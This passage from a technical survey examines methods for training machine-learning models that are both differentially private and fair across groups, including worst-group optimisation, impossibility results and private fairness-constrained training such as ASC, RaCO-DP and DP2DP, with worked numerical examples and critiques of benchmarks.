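How much clipping distorts the weighting depends on the length of the gradients. If none is longer than 0.1, clipping changes nothing and the intended ratio is preserved. If all are longer than 1.9, gradients in both groups reach the clipping bound and each example has the same influence, as if there were no weights.

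In the example, a clipping bound of 5 would restore the ratio but require five times the noise. Applying the weights after clipping, as the reweighting baseline in the original DPSGD-F tests does, also preserves the ratio but requires ten times the noise here.

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues introduce a new baseline, DP-LRW (for "loss reweighting"), which applies the weights before clipping. It is easy to add to existing code, and its privacy accounting covers the noisy group losses in addition to the usual DP-SGD steps.

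### Training on one group at a time

The weights can also determine which examples the algorithm draws, so that it never has to multiply a gradient. Zhou and Bassily (2024), in *Differentially Private Worst-group Risk Minimization*, took this approach in the first systematic theoretical study of the problem. Each step of their algorithm for a fixed dataset works as follows:

1. Pick one group at random, with probability λ_g.
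2. Draw a batch from that group, average its gradients, add Gaussian noise and update the model.
3. Calculate the average loss of every group, add Laplace noise and update the weights.

The final model is the average of the models from all the steps. A group with a large weight is used in more of the steps, but its gradients are not scaled by that weight. The method does not clip gradients, because its analysis assumes that none exceeds a known length.

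For p groups of equal size, K examples in total and d parameters, Zhou and Bassily proved that the expected worst-group training loss exceeds the lowest possible value by at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{p\sqrt d}{K\varepsilon}\right),$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Each group has n = K/p examples, so the bound equals √d/(nε), which is the usual rate for private training on one group's data alone. Data from the other groups therefore do not improve the bound. No private algorithm can do much better in general, because in the hardest cases the problem reduces to learning from a single group.

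The bound applies to the training data. For new people from the same groups, a second algorithm by Zhou and Bassily achieves a bound of √(p/K) + p√d/(Kε), again up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the best possible rate without privacy, and the second is the error added by privacy. A third algorithm can have a better bound when there are many groups. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues consider both algorithms impractical for deep learning, because the second adds noise to complete solutions of an optimisation problem and the third needs a private algorithm for online convex optimisation.

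All these results assume a convex loss, and Zhou and Bassily ran no experiments. The assumption of equal group sizes matters a great deal in practice.

DP-SGD gets much of its privacy from random sampling, because any one person is unlikely to be in a given batch. When the algorithm draws each batch from a single group, members of a small group are much more likely to be in a batch drawn from their group. The group weights depend on the data and could favour any group, so the privacy loss has to be calculated as if every batch came from the smallest one.

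In the CelebA experiments of Cairney-Leeming and colleagues, the smallest group had 1,387 of more than 162,000 images. When the algorithm draws a batch of 256 from that group, each member has about an 18% chance of being included, compared with 0.16% under DP-SGD. To reach ε = 1, the algorithm needed a noise multiplier of 570, while DP-SGD needed 5.08. At a multiplier of 570, the noise added to each coordinate has a standard deviation more than twice the maximum possible norm of the sum of all 256 clipped gradients.

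Cairney-Leeming and colleagues also tried a variant that makes batch size proportional to group size. This reduced the noise multiplier to 5.59, but left only about two images in each batch from the smallest group.

### Sampling by weight in ASC

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues propose ASC (Adaptively Sampled and Clipped Worst-case Group Optimization), which mixes the groups within each batch. For a batch of M examples, it draws m_g = λ_g M from group g, where λ_g is the group's weight. With equal weights and M = 40, it would draw 20 of the 950 majority examples and 20 of the 50 minority ones.

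Each minority member then has a 40% chance of being in the batch, compared with about 2% for each majority member. With a single clipping bound, the minority would have much weaker privacy. ASC therefore lowers the bound for groups that it samples heavily. Write ρ(q, κ) for the privacy loss of one step with sampling rate q and noise multiplier κ. ASC gives group g the largest bound C_g for which

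$$\rho\!\left(\frac{m_g}{n_g},\,\frac{\sigma}{C_g}\right)\le\rho_s .$$

The noise standard deviation, σ, and the privacy budget per step, ρ_s, stay fixed however the weights change. C_g has no simple formula, but one can compute it numerically for every possible batch size before training starts.

Where DPSGD-F raises a struggling group's clipping bound, ASC lowers it and draws more examples from the group instead.

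The privacy theorem uses Rényi differential privacy, a version of the guarantee in which the losses from separate steps simply add up. For T training steps with a weight update every k steps, the total loss is

$$\rho_{\text{total}}=T\rho_s+\Big\lfloor\frac Tk\Big\rfloor\,\rho\!\left(q_\lambda,\frac{\tau}{\zeta}\right),$$

where q_λ is the fraction of each group whose losses the algorithm samples for a weight update. At Rényi order α, a setting of the accounting method, this implies ordinary differential privacy with ε = ρ_total + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

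The proof compares two datasets that differ only in one person's features or class label. That person's group is the same in both, so the guarantee does not hide group membership. The change affects only one group's sum of gradients, and that group's clipping bound is low enough for the noise to limit the privacy loss to ρ_s. ASC can therefore add noise once to the combined sum instead of separately for each group. The changing weights add no further privacy loss because they depend on the data only through noisy losses, which the second term already counts.

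### The limit for very small groups

A lower clipping bound can cancel the benefit of heavier sampling. Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024), in *Subsampling is not Magic*, studied how the sampling rate affects the noise that DP-SGD needs. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues use their result for very long training runs, in which the permitted clipping bound is inversely proportional to the sampling rate. If C₁ is the bound for a group that the algorithm uses in full at every step, the most that group g can contribute to one step is

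$$m_g C_g=m_g\cdot\frac{n_g}{m_g}\,C_1=n_g C_1 .$$

The batch size m_g and the group's weight both cancel, so the limit depends only on how many people are in the group. In the example, the majority can contribute up to 19 times as much as the minority, the same ratio as in DP-SGD.

In this limit, ASC also has the same average update as DP-LRW. Suppose the noise allows DP-SGD a clipping bound of 1 with batches of 40, and allows ASC bounds of 1.9 for the majority and 0.1 for the minority. If every gradient has length 0.5, ASC's 20 majority examples contribute up to 10 and its 20 minority examples up to 2. In an average DP-LRW batch, 38 majority gradients of weighted length 0.263 contribute up to 10, and two minority gradients of length 1 contribute up to 2. The averages match for any weights and gradients because ASC scales an example's sampling rate by the same factor that DP-LRW applies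 to its gradient.

ASC therefore does not really avoid the conflict between clipping and weighting, at least in long runs. Its advantage is that the minority's contribution comes from 20 people instead of two, so it varies far less. Räisä and colleagues found that in shorter runs, a higher sampling rate reduces the effective noise even more than the long-run rule implies, so a heavily sampled minority should be able to contribute somewhat more than its share of the data.

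Cairney-Leeming and colleagues acknowledge that larger groups could overwhelm an extremely small one, though they did not see this in their experiments. The rare digit in their MNIST data made up about 1% of the training set. A group that small can still influence the model if the other groups' gradients shrink as the model learns those groups.

### Sampling variance

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues compared how much each method's update varies from batch to batch before privacy noise is added. In their bounds, v² is the largest variance of the gradients within any group, and Δ is the largest squared distance between any group's average gradient and the weighted average over all groups.

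| Method | Upper bound on sampling variance |
|---|---|
| ASC | v²/M |
| Zhou and Bassily | v²/M + Δ |
| Zhou and Bassily, proportional batches | v²/(smallest group's batch) + Δ |
| DP-LRW | (N/smallest group) · v²/M, plus a term for differences between groups |

The Δ term comes from training on one group at a time. In the earlier example, majority gradients are (1, 0) and minority gradients are (0, 10), so the intended update with equal group weights is (0.5, 5). A step on one group gives (1, 0) or (0, 10), each at a squared distance of about 25 from the intended update, and a larger batch doesn't reduce this distance. ASC takes half of each batch from each group, so its update is always (0.5, 5).

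DP-LRW has high variance because it scales up the gradients of a few minority examples. For two groups of 950 and 50 examples with equal weights and equal within-group variance, the within-group part of its variance is about five times that of ASC.

On unbalanced MNIST, ASC's estimated variance was about 100 times lower than that of either version of Zhou and Bassily's method and, unlike theirs, fell as the batch size grew. The formulas for these estimates leave out clipping, which also limits how far a few heavily weighted examples can move the model.

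For convex losses and no clipping, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues also proved that the error in the worst-group loss is at most proportional to

$$\frac{v_{\text{sample}}+\sigma_{DP}+\tau\sqrt{\log(N^2T)}}{\sqrt T},$$

where v_sample is the square root of the sampling variance and σ_DP measures the privacy noise in the model updates. Longer training reduces the part due to sampling but not the part due to privacy noise, because σ_DP must grow roughly with √T for a fixed ε. Lower sampling variance therefore helps most when the privacy noise is not already the larger problem.

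### The benchmark at ε = 1

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues ran the first experimental comparison of private worst-group methods, using three datasets. In unbalanced MNIST, each of the ten digits is a group. The CelebA model again predicts sex, but the groups are now blond men, blond women, non-blond men and non-blond women. Its training started from a network pretrained on public photographs. Bank Account Fraud contains applications to open bank accounts, divided into four groups by whether the application is fraudulent or honest and whether the applicant is under or over 50.

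The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA) and the average accuracy across groups, in percent, with standard deviations over five runs. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues added clipping to Zhou and Bassily's algorithm and replaced the Laplace noise with Gaussian noise.

| Method | MNIST WGA | MNIST average | CelebA WGA | CelebA average | Bank Fraud WGA | Bank Fraud average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
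| ASC | 75.2 ± 1.2 | 86.3 ± 0.2 | 64.4 ± 2.9 | 75.9 ± 0.9 | 46.3 ± 2.0 | 57.8 ± 0.5 |
| DP-LRW | 62.8 ± 2.2 | 74.7 ± 0.5 | 28.3 ± 0.6 | 72.5 ± 0.3 | 44.9 ± 2.4 | 56.2 ± 1.5 |
| DP-SGD | 20.4 ± 3.3 | 84.8 ± 0.3 | 16.7 ± 0.8 | 67.8 ± 0.3 | 0.9 ± 0.5 | 50.0 ± 0.1 |
| DPSGD-F | 5.5 ± 1.6 | 81.6 ± 0.9 | 8.8 ± 3.5 | 50.9 ± 1.3 | 3.8 ± 1.0 | 49.5 ± 0.3 |
| Zhou and Bassily, adapted | 1.3 ± 0.2 | 13.1 ± 0.8 | 4.6 ± 4.1 | 51.2 ± 1.1 | 39.9 ± 1.9 | 53.7 ± 1.4 |
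| Same, proportional batches | 7.5 ± 2.4 | 22.0 ± 1.7 | 34.0 ± 7.8 | 64.2 ± 2.7 | 35.7 ± 4.3 | 54.3 ± 1.3 |

ASC had the highest worst-group accuracy and the highest average accuracy on all three datasets, so helping the worst-off group did not lower its average accuracy below that of the other methods. Its lead was largest on CelebA, where it beat the next best method by 30 points. On Bank Fraud, its lead over DP-LRW was within one standard deviation.

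The Bank Fraud result is still poor. ASC's worst-group accuracy was 46.3%, below the roughly 50% that random guessing would achieve in every group with two classes. DP-SGD scored 0.9% because it labelled almost every application honest. The adapted Zhou and Bassily algorithm reached 39.9%, but with noise multipliers of 600 or more and an average accuracy of 53.7%, it may have been little better than guessing. On a two-class task, a method can gain many points of worst-group accuracy over a model that almost always predicts one class just by making its errors more random.

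Part of ASC's gain on MNIST probably comes from a weak baseline. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues tried only two learning rates there, 0.01 and 0.001, and a single clipping bound. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, tuned DP-SGD with a constant clipping bound reached 62.6% accuracy on the worst digit at the same ε, although with a different network and somewhat more images of the rare digit. ASC's advantage over well-tuned DP-SGD could therefore be much smaller than 55 points.

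The benchmark uses worst-group accuracy on a validation set to choose each method's settings and does not count this search in ε. It also leaves out DPSGD-Global-Adapt. It includes no non-private model, so it does not show how much of the remaining error comes from privacy.

DPSGD-F seems to do poorly only under strong privacy. When Cairney-Leeming and colleagues varied ε on MNIST from 0.1 to 5, DPSGD-F's worst-group accuracy improved considerably above ε = 1. This fits the better results in the original experiments, which used a looser guarantee. ASC had the highest worst-group accuracy across the range and DP-LRW the second highest, though every method did badly at the smallest ε.

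### Privacy noise as regularisation

Differential privacy can help worst-group training. In *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*, Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2024) trained models on four varied tasks, with and without differential privacy, using both the average loss and group distributionally robust optimisation (the min-max objective over groups). Privacy widened the performance differences between groups under the average loss, as in earlier work, but narrowed them under the robust objective.

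Hansen and colleagues explain this by treating privacy as a form of regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. A large network can memorise its training examples until every group has a loss near zero. The group weights then barely change, even if the model does badly on new people from one group. Clipping and noise make memorisation harder, so a group's training loss remains a better guide to how well the model will perform on new people from that group.

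*What You See is What You Get* (2022) used private training when optimising for the worst-off group, to keep that group's loss on new data close to its training loss. The benefit is probably greatest for models that would otherwise overfit. A smaller gap between groups does not guarantee that anyone is better off.

### Robust training without groups

All these methods need group labels during training. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Private Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization under Distributional Uncertainty*, avoid them by giving every example its own weight. (Difei Xu is not the Depeng Xu who led the work on DPSGD-F.) Their objective is

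$$\min_\theta\;\max_{p}\;\sum_{i=1}^n p_i\,\ell(z_i,\theta)-\beta\,D\big(p,\tfrac1n\big),$$

where the weights p_i add up to 1 and D measures how far they are from equal. Without this penalty, all the weight would go to the single worst example. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, the best weights are proportional to e^{ℓ_i/β} and the inner maximum becomes

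$$\beta\,\ln\!\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\ell(z_i,\theta)/\beta}\Big).$$

With β = 1, an example with a loss of 3 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with a loss of 1. As β increases from near zero, the objective moves from close to the highest loss in the dataset to close to the ordinary average loss. Members of a badly served minority gain weight automatically, but so do mislabelled records and unusual members of the majority.

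These weights create a privacy problem because each one depends on everyone else's loss. Xu and colleagues offer two solutions. DP Recursive-SPIDER, for the Kullback–Leibler version, keeps a running estimate of the sum inside the logarithm. DP Double-SPIDER, which also works for other divergences, adds a variable that serves as a common reference level for the losses. When that variable is fixed, the objective is a sum of one term per person.

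Both algorithms compute a fresh noisy gradient only every few steps. In between, they estimate how much the gradient has changed since the previous step. The change is small when the model moves little, so it needs less noise. Xu and colleagues proved that, for bounded and smooth losses, the expected length of the objective's gradient at the final model is at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\Big(\frac{\sqrt d}{n\varepsilon}\Big)^{2/3}\right).$$

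Unlike Zhou and Bassily's proof, this one does not require convexity, but the result is weaker because a small gradient means only that small changes to the model would barely improve the objective, which may still be high.

In one experiment, Xu and colleagues cut five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes to 100 training images each. At ε = 1, their two algorithms reached about 56% accuracy, compared with 45% and 46% for two earlier private min-max methods. These figures cover the whole test set, in which all ten classes are equally common. A model that recognised the five common classes perfectly and never predicted the others would score 50%, so the gain could have come entirely from the common classes. The main comparisons on the other datasets also use overall accuracy, so they don't show whether the worst-off group benefited.

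Xu and colleagues also tested how well an attacker could tell which images were in the training set. The attack had an AUC of about 0.97 against DP Double-SPIDER at every ε from 0.1 to 10, and 0.78 to 0.82 against DP Recursive-SPIDER. If training and non-training images came from the same population, a guarantee of ε = 0.1 would limit any attack to an AUC of about 0.53. If the non-training images came from the balanced test set, the difference in class frequencies could explain some of the attack's success, but it would not easily explain an AUC of 0.97. The implementation may therefore not meet the theorem's privacy guarantee.

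## Training under explicit fairness constraints and what can be proved

Worst-group training is meant to lower the loss of whichever group has the highest loss, but it doesn't limit how differently a model may treat two groups. A developer who needs such a limit can add it to the training problem as a constraint, for example that the true positive rates of men and women may differ by at most 5 percentage points. It is harder to establish how strongly an algorithm can guarantee that the constraint will be met while also protecting privacy.

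### Why private training cannot guarantee fairness on every run

Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) gave the first theoretical answer in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, arguing that differential privacy can rule out exactly equal error rates, even if the algorithm knows the whole population. One rule they studied, equality of opportunity, requires the same true positive rate in every group. Under pure differential privacy, where δ = 0, an algorithm that always satisfies this rule can be no more accurate than a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same prediction.

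In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Agarwal found a gap in their proof. The classifier that was supposed to be unfair had a true positive rate of 1 in both groups. Agarwal then proved the following stronger version.

1. Take any classifier h that the algorithm has some chance of producing on some dataset. Adding or removing one record can shrink that chance by at most a factor of e^ε, so it cannot fall to zero.
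2. A chain of such changes leads from any dataset to any other. The algorithm therefore has some chance of producing h on every dataset.
3. If the algorithm is always fair, h must be fair whatever the population looks like.
4. Suppose h is not constant. Then it accepts someone in one group and rejects someone in the other. (If two people with different predictions belong to the same group, anybody from the other group differs from one of them.)
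5. Imagine a population made up only of people with the same features as these two, where each group includes some people who deserve acceptance. The true positive rate of h is 0 in one group and 1 in the other, so h is unfair. An algorithm that is always fair can therefore produce only constant classifiers.

Allowing a small difference between groups does not help, because the difference in step 5 is as large as it can be. Step 1 fails when δ is positive, since an output with probability below δ may become impossible when one record changes. But this does little to help DP-SGD, because Gaussian noise gives every region of the parameter space a nonzero probability on every dataset. Practical methods instead drop the requirement that every run be fair.

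The theorem rules out guaranteed fairness, but it holds even if the unfair result would never occur in practice. With ε = 1 and 1,000 records, turning one dataset into another can take 2,000 additions and removals, so the chance of producing h could shrink by a factor of e²⁰⁰⁰. Cummings and colleagues also showed that a private algorithm can be accurate and approximately fair with high probability.

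### Limits for rare subpopulations

Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, criticised these impossibility proofs for covering only pure differential privacy and for not showing how unfairness grows as privacy becomes stricter. They studied a population with a few common subpopulations and very many rare ones. Each subpopulation has one correct label, and knowing one subpopulation's label gives no information about the labels of the others.

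The simplest case has δ = 0 and two equally likely labels. If a subpopulation has s records in the training data, changing all their labels can change the probability of any prediction by at most a factor of e^{sε}. Let a be the probability of a correct prediction when the true label is 1, and b the probability when it is 0. Then

$$a\le e^{s\varepsilon}(1-b),\qquad b\le e^{s\varepsilon}(1-a),$$

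and adding the two inequalities shows that the average error is at least 1/(1 + e^{sε}). At ε = 0.1, any private algorithm gets a subpopulation with five records wrong at least 38% of the time. At ε = 1, the minimum is 27% for one record and 5% for three. At ε = 4, it is under 2% even for one record.

The general lemma of Sanyal and colleagues holds for a small δ and any number of labels. They also proved that for ε below 1.11, there are populations on which a private algorithm has an overall error of at most 2.5% but an error at least 50 percentage points higher on the rare subpopulations. This theorem assumes that the algorithm makes no mistakes on subpopulations that appear more than once.

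Privacy causes only part of that difference. In an example from the paper, eight common subpopulations make up 80% of the population, and 100,000 rare ones share the rest. The algorithm flips each of 100,000 training labels with probability 47.5%, which gives ε = 0.1, and then takes a majority vote within each subpopulation. About 82% of the rare subpopulations do not appear in the data, so their predicted labels are guesses even without privacy. The error on rare subpopulations is about 50% with privacy and 41% without, which exceeds the overall error by 40 points with privacy and 33 without.

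The general theorem assumes that each rare subpopulation appears at most once on average, so many of them are always missing. Privacy would matter far more if each appeared about three times, because the non-private vote would be wrong for about 2% of people in rare subpopulations and the private one for about 47%.

These limits also don't explain the losses measured under DP-SGD. With 500 records of a rare digit and ε near 6, the minimum error they imply is practically zero, although real images vary, which makes them harder to learn than identical records. Most of the loss must therefore come from the training method or the difficulty of the task.

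Sanyal and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. They used 11 attributes to split the CelebA photographs into subpopulations and treated those with fewer than 40 test images as the minority. The minority fell further behind in accuracy as ε decreased. When they split the photographs by 11 other attributes, which gave subpopulations of similar sizes, private training did not cause the same harm, so size alone did not determine which groups lost accuracy.

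### How far privacy can move a model

In *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022) gave a more encouraging result, a bound on the difference in fairness between a private model θ̃ and the best non-private model θ*. F_k is the fairness level of group k, which for accuracy parity is the group's accuracy minus the overall accuracy.

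The proof has two parts. A small change to the parameters can alter a prediction only if the model's margin, the lead of the correct class over its closest rival (negative if the model is wrong), is close to zero. This gives

$$|F_k(\tilde\theta)-F_k(\theta^*)|\le\chi_k\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|,$$

where χ_k is large if many people have margins near zero. The second part bounds the distance between the models. Under output perturbation, which adds noise only to the finished parameters, with probability at least 1 − ζ,

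$$\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|\le\frac{G\sqrt{32\,d\,\ln(1.25/\delta)\,\ln(2/\zeta)}}{\mu\,n\,\varepsilon}.$$

Here d is the number of parameters, n is the number of training records, G limits how steep the loss can be, and μ measures how strongly the loss curves. The difference in fairness therefore shrinks at the rate √d/n. A similar bound, with larger factors, holds for DP-SGD.

Mangold and colleagues calculated a bound for logistic regression at ε = 1 that holds with 99% probability. On CelebA, with about 40 parameters and 182,339 training records, privacy could change accuracy parity by at most 9.8 percentage points. On census data, with about 10 parameters and 1.5 million records, the bound was 0.26 points. The changes they observed in 100 private models were smaller than these bounds.

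The bound is of little use for large models. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's digit classifier had roughly 10,000 times as many parameters as the CelebA model, which would make the bound about 100 times as large. At nearly 1,000 percentage points, it would be too large to rule anything out. Even with 1.5 million census records, the bound for a model of that size would be about 54 points. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, which excludes ordinary neural networks.

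The result can apply to the training data or to the whole population, but estimating it for the population from a sample adds error, which is largest for small groups. The result is also only relative to the non-private model, so if that model is unfair, a private model close to it will be unfair too.

The bound is consistent with the limits for rare subpopulations. A model trained on only one example from a subpopulation will usually have a small margin on it, which makes χ_k large and the bound weak.

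### Turning a fairness rule into a constraint

To control fairness directly, a developer can minimise the loss L(θ) subject to limits Γ_j(θ) ≤ γ_j. Each Γ_j measures a difference between groups, and γ_j is the largest difference the developer will accept. The usual approach gives each constraint a multiplier λ_j and solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;L(\theta)+\sum_j\lambda_j\big(\Gamma_j(\theta)-\gamma_j\big).$$

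Training alternates between updating the model to reduce the whole expression and updating the multipliers. Each multiplier rises if its constraint is violated and falls if the constraint is met with room to spare. Suppose a model accepts 60% of men and 40% of women, and the gap may be at most 5 points. The gap exceeds the limit by 15 points, or 0.15, so with a step size of 0.5 the multiplier rises by 0.075. If the gap persists, the multiplier keeps rising until the fairness term outweighs the loss.

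Meeting a fairness constraint does not necessarily protect the group that loses accuracy. In the Adult data used by Demelius and colleagues, 31% of men and 12% of women have high incomes, so a perfectly accurate model violates demographic parity by 19 points. A model has to make mistakes to reduce this gap to 5 points. Because women make up about a third of the dataset, it makes the fewest mistakes by wrongly predicting a high income for 14% of women. This meets the constraint, but all the errors are on women, the smaller group.

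As with the penalties on unequal harm, per-example clipping alone cannot make these constraints private, because a group's acceptance rate depends on all its members. Private methods therefore add noise to the group statistics as well as to the model or its updates.

### Private equalized odds

In *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2018) designed two algorithms for equalized odds. Both allow small differences in error rates between groups, and their fairness guarantees hold only with high probability. Their basic privacy guarantee covers only the protected attribute.

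The simpler algorithm corrects an existing classifier that was trained without the protected attribute. It counts how many people fall into each combination of group, true outcome and prediction, and adds noise to these counts. It then solves a small optimisation problem to decide how often to change each prediction in each group. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the remaining violation is at most

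$$\frac{1}{n_{\min}\,\varepsilon},$$

where n_min is the number of people in the smallest combination of group and true outcome. At ε = 1, that is about 1 percentage point for 100 people and 10 points for 10 people. The method works with any classifier, convex or not, but it needs to know each person's group when making predictions.

The second algorithm avoids this by treating training as a game between a Learner, which chooses classifiers, and an Auditor, which raises the multipliers of violated constraints. The Auditor adds Laplace noise to its updates to protect individuals' privacy, and the Learner chooses its classifiers with a private procedure. The result is a random mixture of classifiers.

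Its guarantee depends on B, the maximum total size of the multipliers. For classifiers of complexity v (their VC dimension), m records, A groups and a smallest combination with a share q of the data, the bounds are roughly

$$\text{violation}\le\frac1B+\frac1q\sqrt{\frac{Av}{m\varepsilon}},\qquad \text{extra error}\le\frac Bq\sqrt{\frac{Av}{m\varepsilon}}.$$

With a million records, two groups, v = 10, q = 0.1 and ε = 1, setting B = 10 limits the violation to at most about 14 points, but the extra error could be 45 points. Lowering B to 2 limits the extra error to at most 9 points, but the violation could be 54. More training steps would remove this conflict in non-private training, but in private training they also require more noise.

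Jagielski and colleagues state both guarantees for the training data, and extending them to new people requires standard sampling bounds. The guarantees do not require convexity, but the second algorithm assumes a subroutine that can find the best classifier. In practice, this subroutine has to be a heuristic.

Cuong Tran and colleagues applied Lagrange multipliers to neural networks in 2020. Their Lagrangian dual method alternates between noisy updates of the model and the multipliers, and its privacy protection covers only the sensitive attribute. It can train non-convex models. Mangold and colleagues place it among methods with limited theoretical guarantees, so the evidence that it meets its constraints, on training data or new data, is mainly experimental.

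### Private rate-constrained optimisation

*Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (Yaghini, Menart and colleagues, 2025) presents a more general method, RaCO-DP. It accepts any constraint built from prediction rates in different parts of the data, including demographic parity, equalized odds and a maximum false negative rate. Its privacy guarantee covers whole records, with δ > 0, and it lets the user set a tolerance instead of requiring exact equality.

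The developer first divides the data into parts that do not overlap. For demographic parity, these are the groups, and for equalized odds, they are the combinations of group and true class. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch as in DP-SGD.
2. For every part and class, add up the model's predicted probabilities for that class. Add Laplace noise to each total.
3. Add the totals for all classes to estimate how many people from each part are in the batch.
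4. Compute each person's gradient from the ordinary loss and the constraints, using these noisy sizes.
5. Clip these gradients and update the model as in DP-SGD.
6. Calculate the constraint violations from the same noisy totals and update the multipliers.

The totals in step 2 need little noise. Each person belongs to one part and their predicted probabilities add up to 1, so one person can change all the totals together by at most 1. Steps 3 and 6 only process the noisy totals, so they add nothing to the privacy loss. The accountant has to cover only the totals and the noisy gradients.

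For a single constraint between two groups, person i's gradient before clipping is

$$\frac{1}{qN}\nabla\ell_i\;\pm\;\frac{\lambda}{\hat b_{k}}\nabla s_i,$$

where qN is the expected batch size, s_i is the model's probability of accepting that person and b̂_k is the noisy size of their group in the batch. The sign is positive for the group with the higher acceptance rate and negative for the other.

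Suppose a batch of 500 has 300 men, whose acceptance probabilities add up to 180, and 200 women, whose probabilities add up to 80. The true rates are 60% and 40%. After noise, the totals might be 182 accepted and 119 rejected for men, and 79 accepted and 122 rejected for women. The estimated rates are then 60.5% and 39.3%, a gap of 21.2 points. With a tolerance of 5 points and a step size of 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.016. The next model update lowers men's acceptance probabilities and raises women's.

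In this example, the constraint term has a weight of about 2.5λ for each woman in the batch, relative to the ordinary loss. For a group with only five members in the batch, the weight would be 100λ. Clipping would then remove much of the correction, as it does when a developer reweights small groups before clipping, and noise equivalent to one or two people would badly distort the group's estimated rate.

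Clipping alone can prevent a model from meeting a constraint on its error rates. Yaghini and colleagues required a false negative rate of zero on the Adult dataset and added no privacy noise. With clipping bounds of 2 or less, the rate stayed above 60%, and the model met the constraint only once the bound reached about 12.5. Less demanding constraints allowed smaller bounds.

### What the convergence proof covers

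Unlike the convergence bound for worst-group training, the proof for RaCO-DP does not require a convex loss. It shows that, with high probability, at least one model during training is close to a stationary point, where small changes would barely improve the combined objective. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the remaining error is at most

$$\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{n\varepsilon}\right)^{1/3}+\left(\frac{1}{n\varepsilon}\right)^{1/4},$$

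where d is the number of parameters and n is now the size of the smallest part of the data. Halving the first term takes eight times as many people in that part, and halving the second takes sixteen times as many.

This result is weaker than a fairness guarantee because a stationary point need not satisfy the constraints. It also applies only to the training data. The proof assumes an upper limit on the multipliers and no gradient clipping, but the experiments used clipping and set no upper limit.

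The experimental results are nevertheless good. On CelebA, a network with 6.4 million parameters reached 90% accuracy at ε = 1 with a demographic parity gap of 10 points, compared with 95% for a non-private model. On Adult, logistic regression was about 85% accurate at ε = 1, 82% at ε = 0.1 and 80% at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.01, the strictest setting, the gap averaged about 17 points and varied much more between runs than at the other two.

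On three standard datasets, RaCO-DP was more accurate than earlier private methods at the same level of disparity. One of those methods, DP-FERMI, minimises a substitute for the fairness measure, and in its published tests the privacy protection covered only the sensitive attribute. RaCO-DP took about 0.06 milliseconds per step on Adult, compared with 0.04 for DP-SGD and 85 for DP-FERMI.

The method also handled 18 groups at once on census employment data. On a heart disease dataset, it had a false negative rate of 60% at 87.5% accuracy, while its non-private counterpart had a false negative rate of 58%. Both rates are poor for a medical test, but they are so close that privacy was not the main obstacle.

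These experiments mostly report overall accuracy and the size of the constraint violation. They show that private models can have similar prediction rates across groups, but not whether the groups that lose the most accuracy under DP-SGD regained it.

### FairDP's certificate

FairDP, by Khang Tran and colleagues, trains a separate copy of the model on each group and averages the copies. Its certificate, a calculated upper limit on the difference between groups, relies on the privacy noise.

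As a simplified example, suppose a person's score is a fixed value plus Gaussian noise from the last training update, and the model accepts anyone with a positive score. If every fixed value lies within half a standard deviation of zero, each person's probability of acceptance is between 31% and 69%, so the average acceptance rates of two groups can differ by at most 38 percentage points. If the fixed values lie within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero, the limit is 8 points.

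More noise therefore gives a tighter limit on the gap, but it also brings every prediction closer to a coin toss. The limit in this example applies to probabilities averaged over the training noise, so a single trained model can have a larger gap. The argument uses only the noise in the last update, so it does not need a convex loss. It also applies to new people if their scores are within the assumed range.

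### Demographic parity for several classes

Correcting a model after training makes it easier to prove guarantees for people outside the training data. *Differentially Private Fair Binary Classifications* (2024) combines classifiers trained on separate groups into one private classifier with provable demographic parity, for two-class tasks. *Fairness Meets Privacy* (Say, Denis and Pinot, 2025) extends private demographic parity to any number of classes with a method called DP2DP.

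The developer first trains a private model that estimates the probability p̄_k of each class k. DP2DP then uses a second dataset, which needs group labels but no class labels, to adjust the predictions. It adds noise to the two groups' shares of this dataset and learns an adjustment Δ_k for each class. For a person in group s, where s is 1 or −1, the final prediction is the class with the highest value of

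$$\bar\pi_s\,\bar p_k-s\,\Delta_k,$$

where π̄_s is the noisy share of the person's group. Each Δ_k is the difference between two multipliers, which DP2DP learns by gradient descent with Gaussian noise.

Suppose the groups are equally large and the adjustment is 0.03 for "high income" and zero for "low income". The model then predicts a high income for men if their estimated probability of having one is above 53%, and for women if it is above 47%. Two people with the same estimated probability can therefore receive different predictions because of their sex, which may be unlawful in some uses.

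The adjustment uses little of the privacy budget because it has only two multipliers per class, compared with hundreds of thousands of weights in a small neural network. If the two datasets contain different people, the overall privacy guarantee is the weaker of the two datasets' guarantees.

Say and colleagues proved that the expected demographic parity gap on new people is at most

$$\rho+C\,\frac{\ln N}{\sqrt N},$$

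where ρ is the chosen tolerance, N is the size of the second dataset and C depends on the number of classes, the size of the smaller group and the noise. The fraction is about 0.09 for 10,000 people and 0.014 for a million. Apart from the logarithm, this is the best known rate without privacy. The bound holds for any first-stage model, including a neural network, but only on average over the data and the noise. It covers two groups, and the developer must know each person's group when making predictions.

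On Adult, DP2DP made fewer errors than earlier private methods at both ε = 0.5 and ε = 1, with a similar or smaller gap. Its results were also close to those of its non-private version. Say and colleagues did not compare it with RaCO-DP.

The proof does not quite cover these experiments. The simplified bound assumes N² training steps, or about 95 million for the Adult data, but the experiments used 100. The theory also requires a fixed step size of at most 0.00002 at the chosen settings, whereas the experiments used a step size that started at 1 and fell to 0.1.

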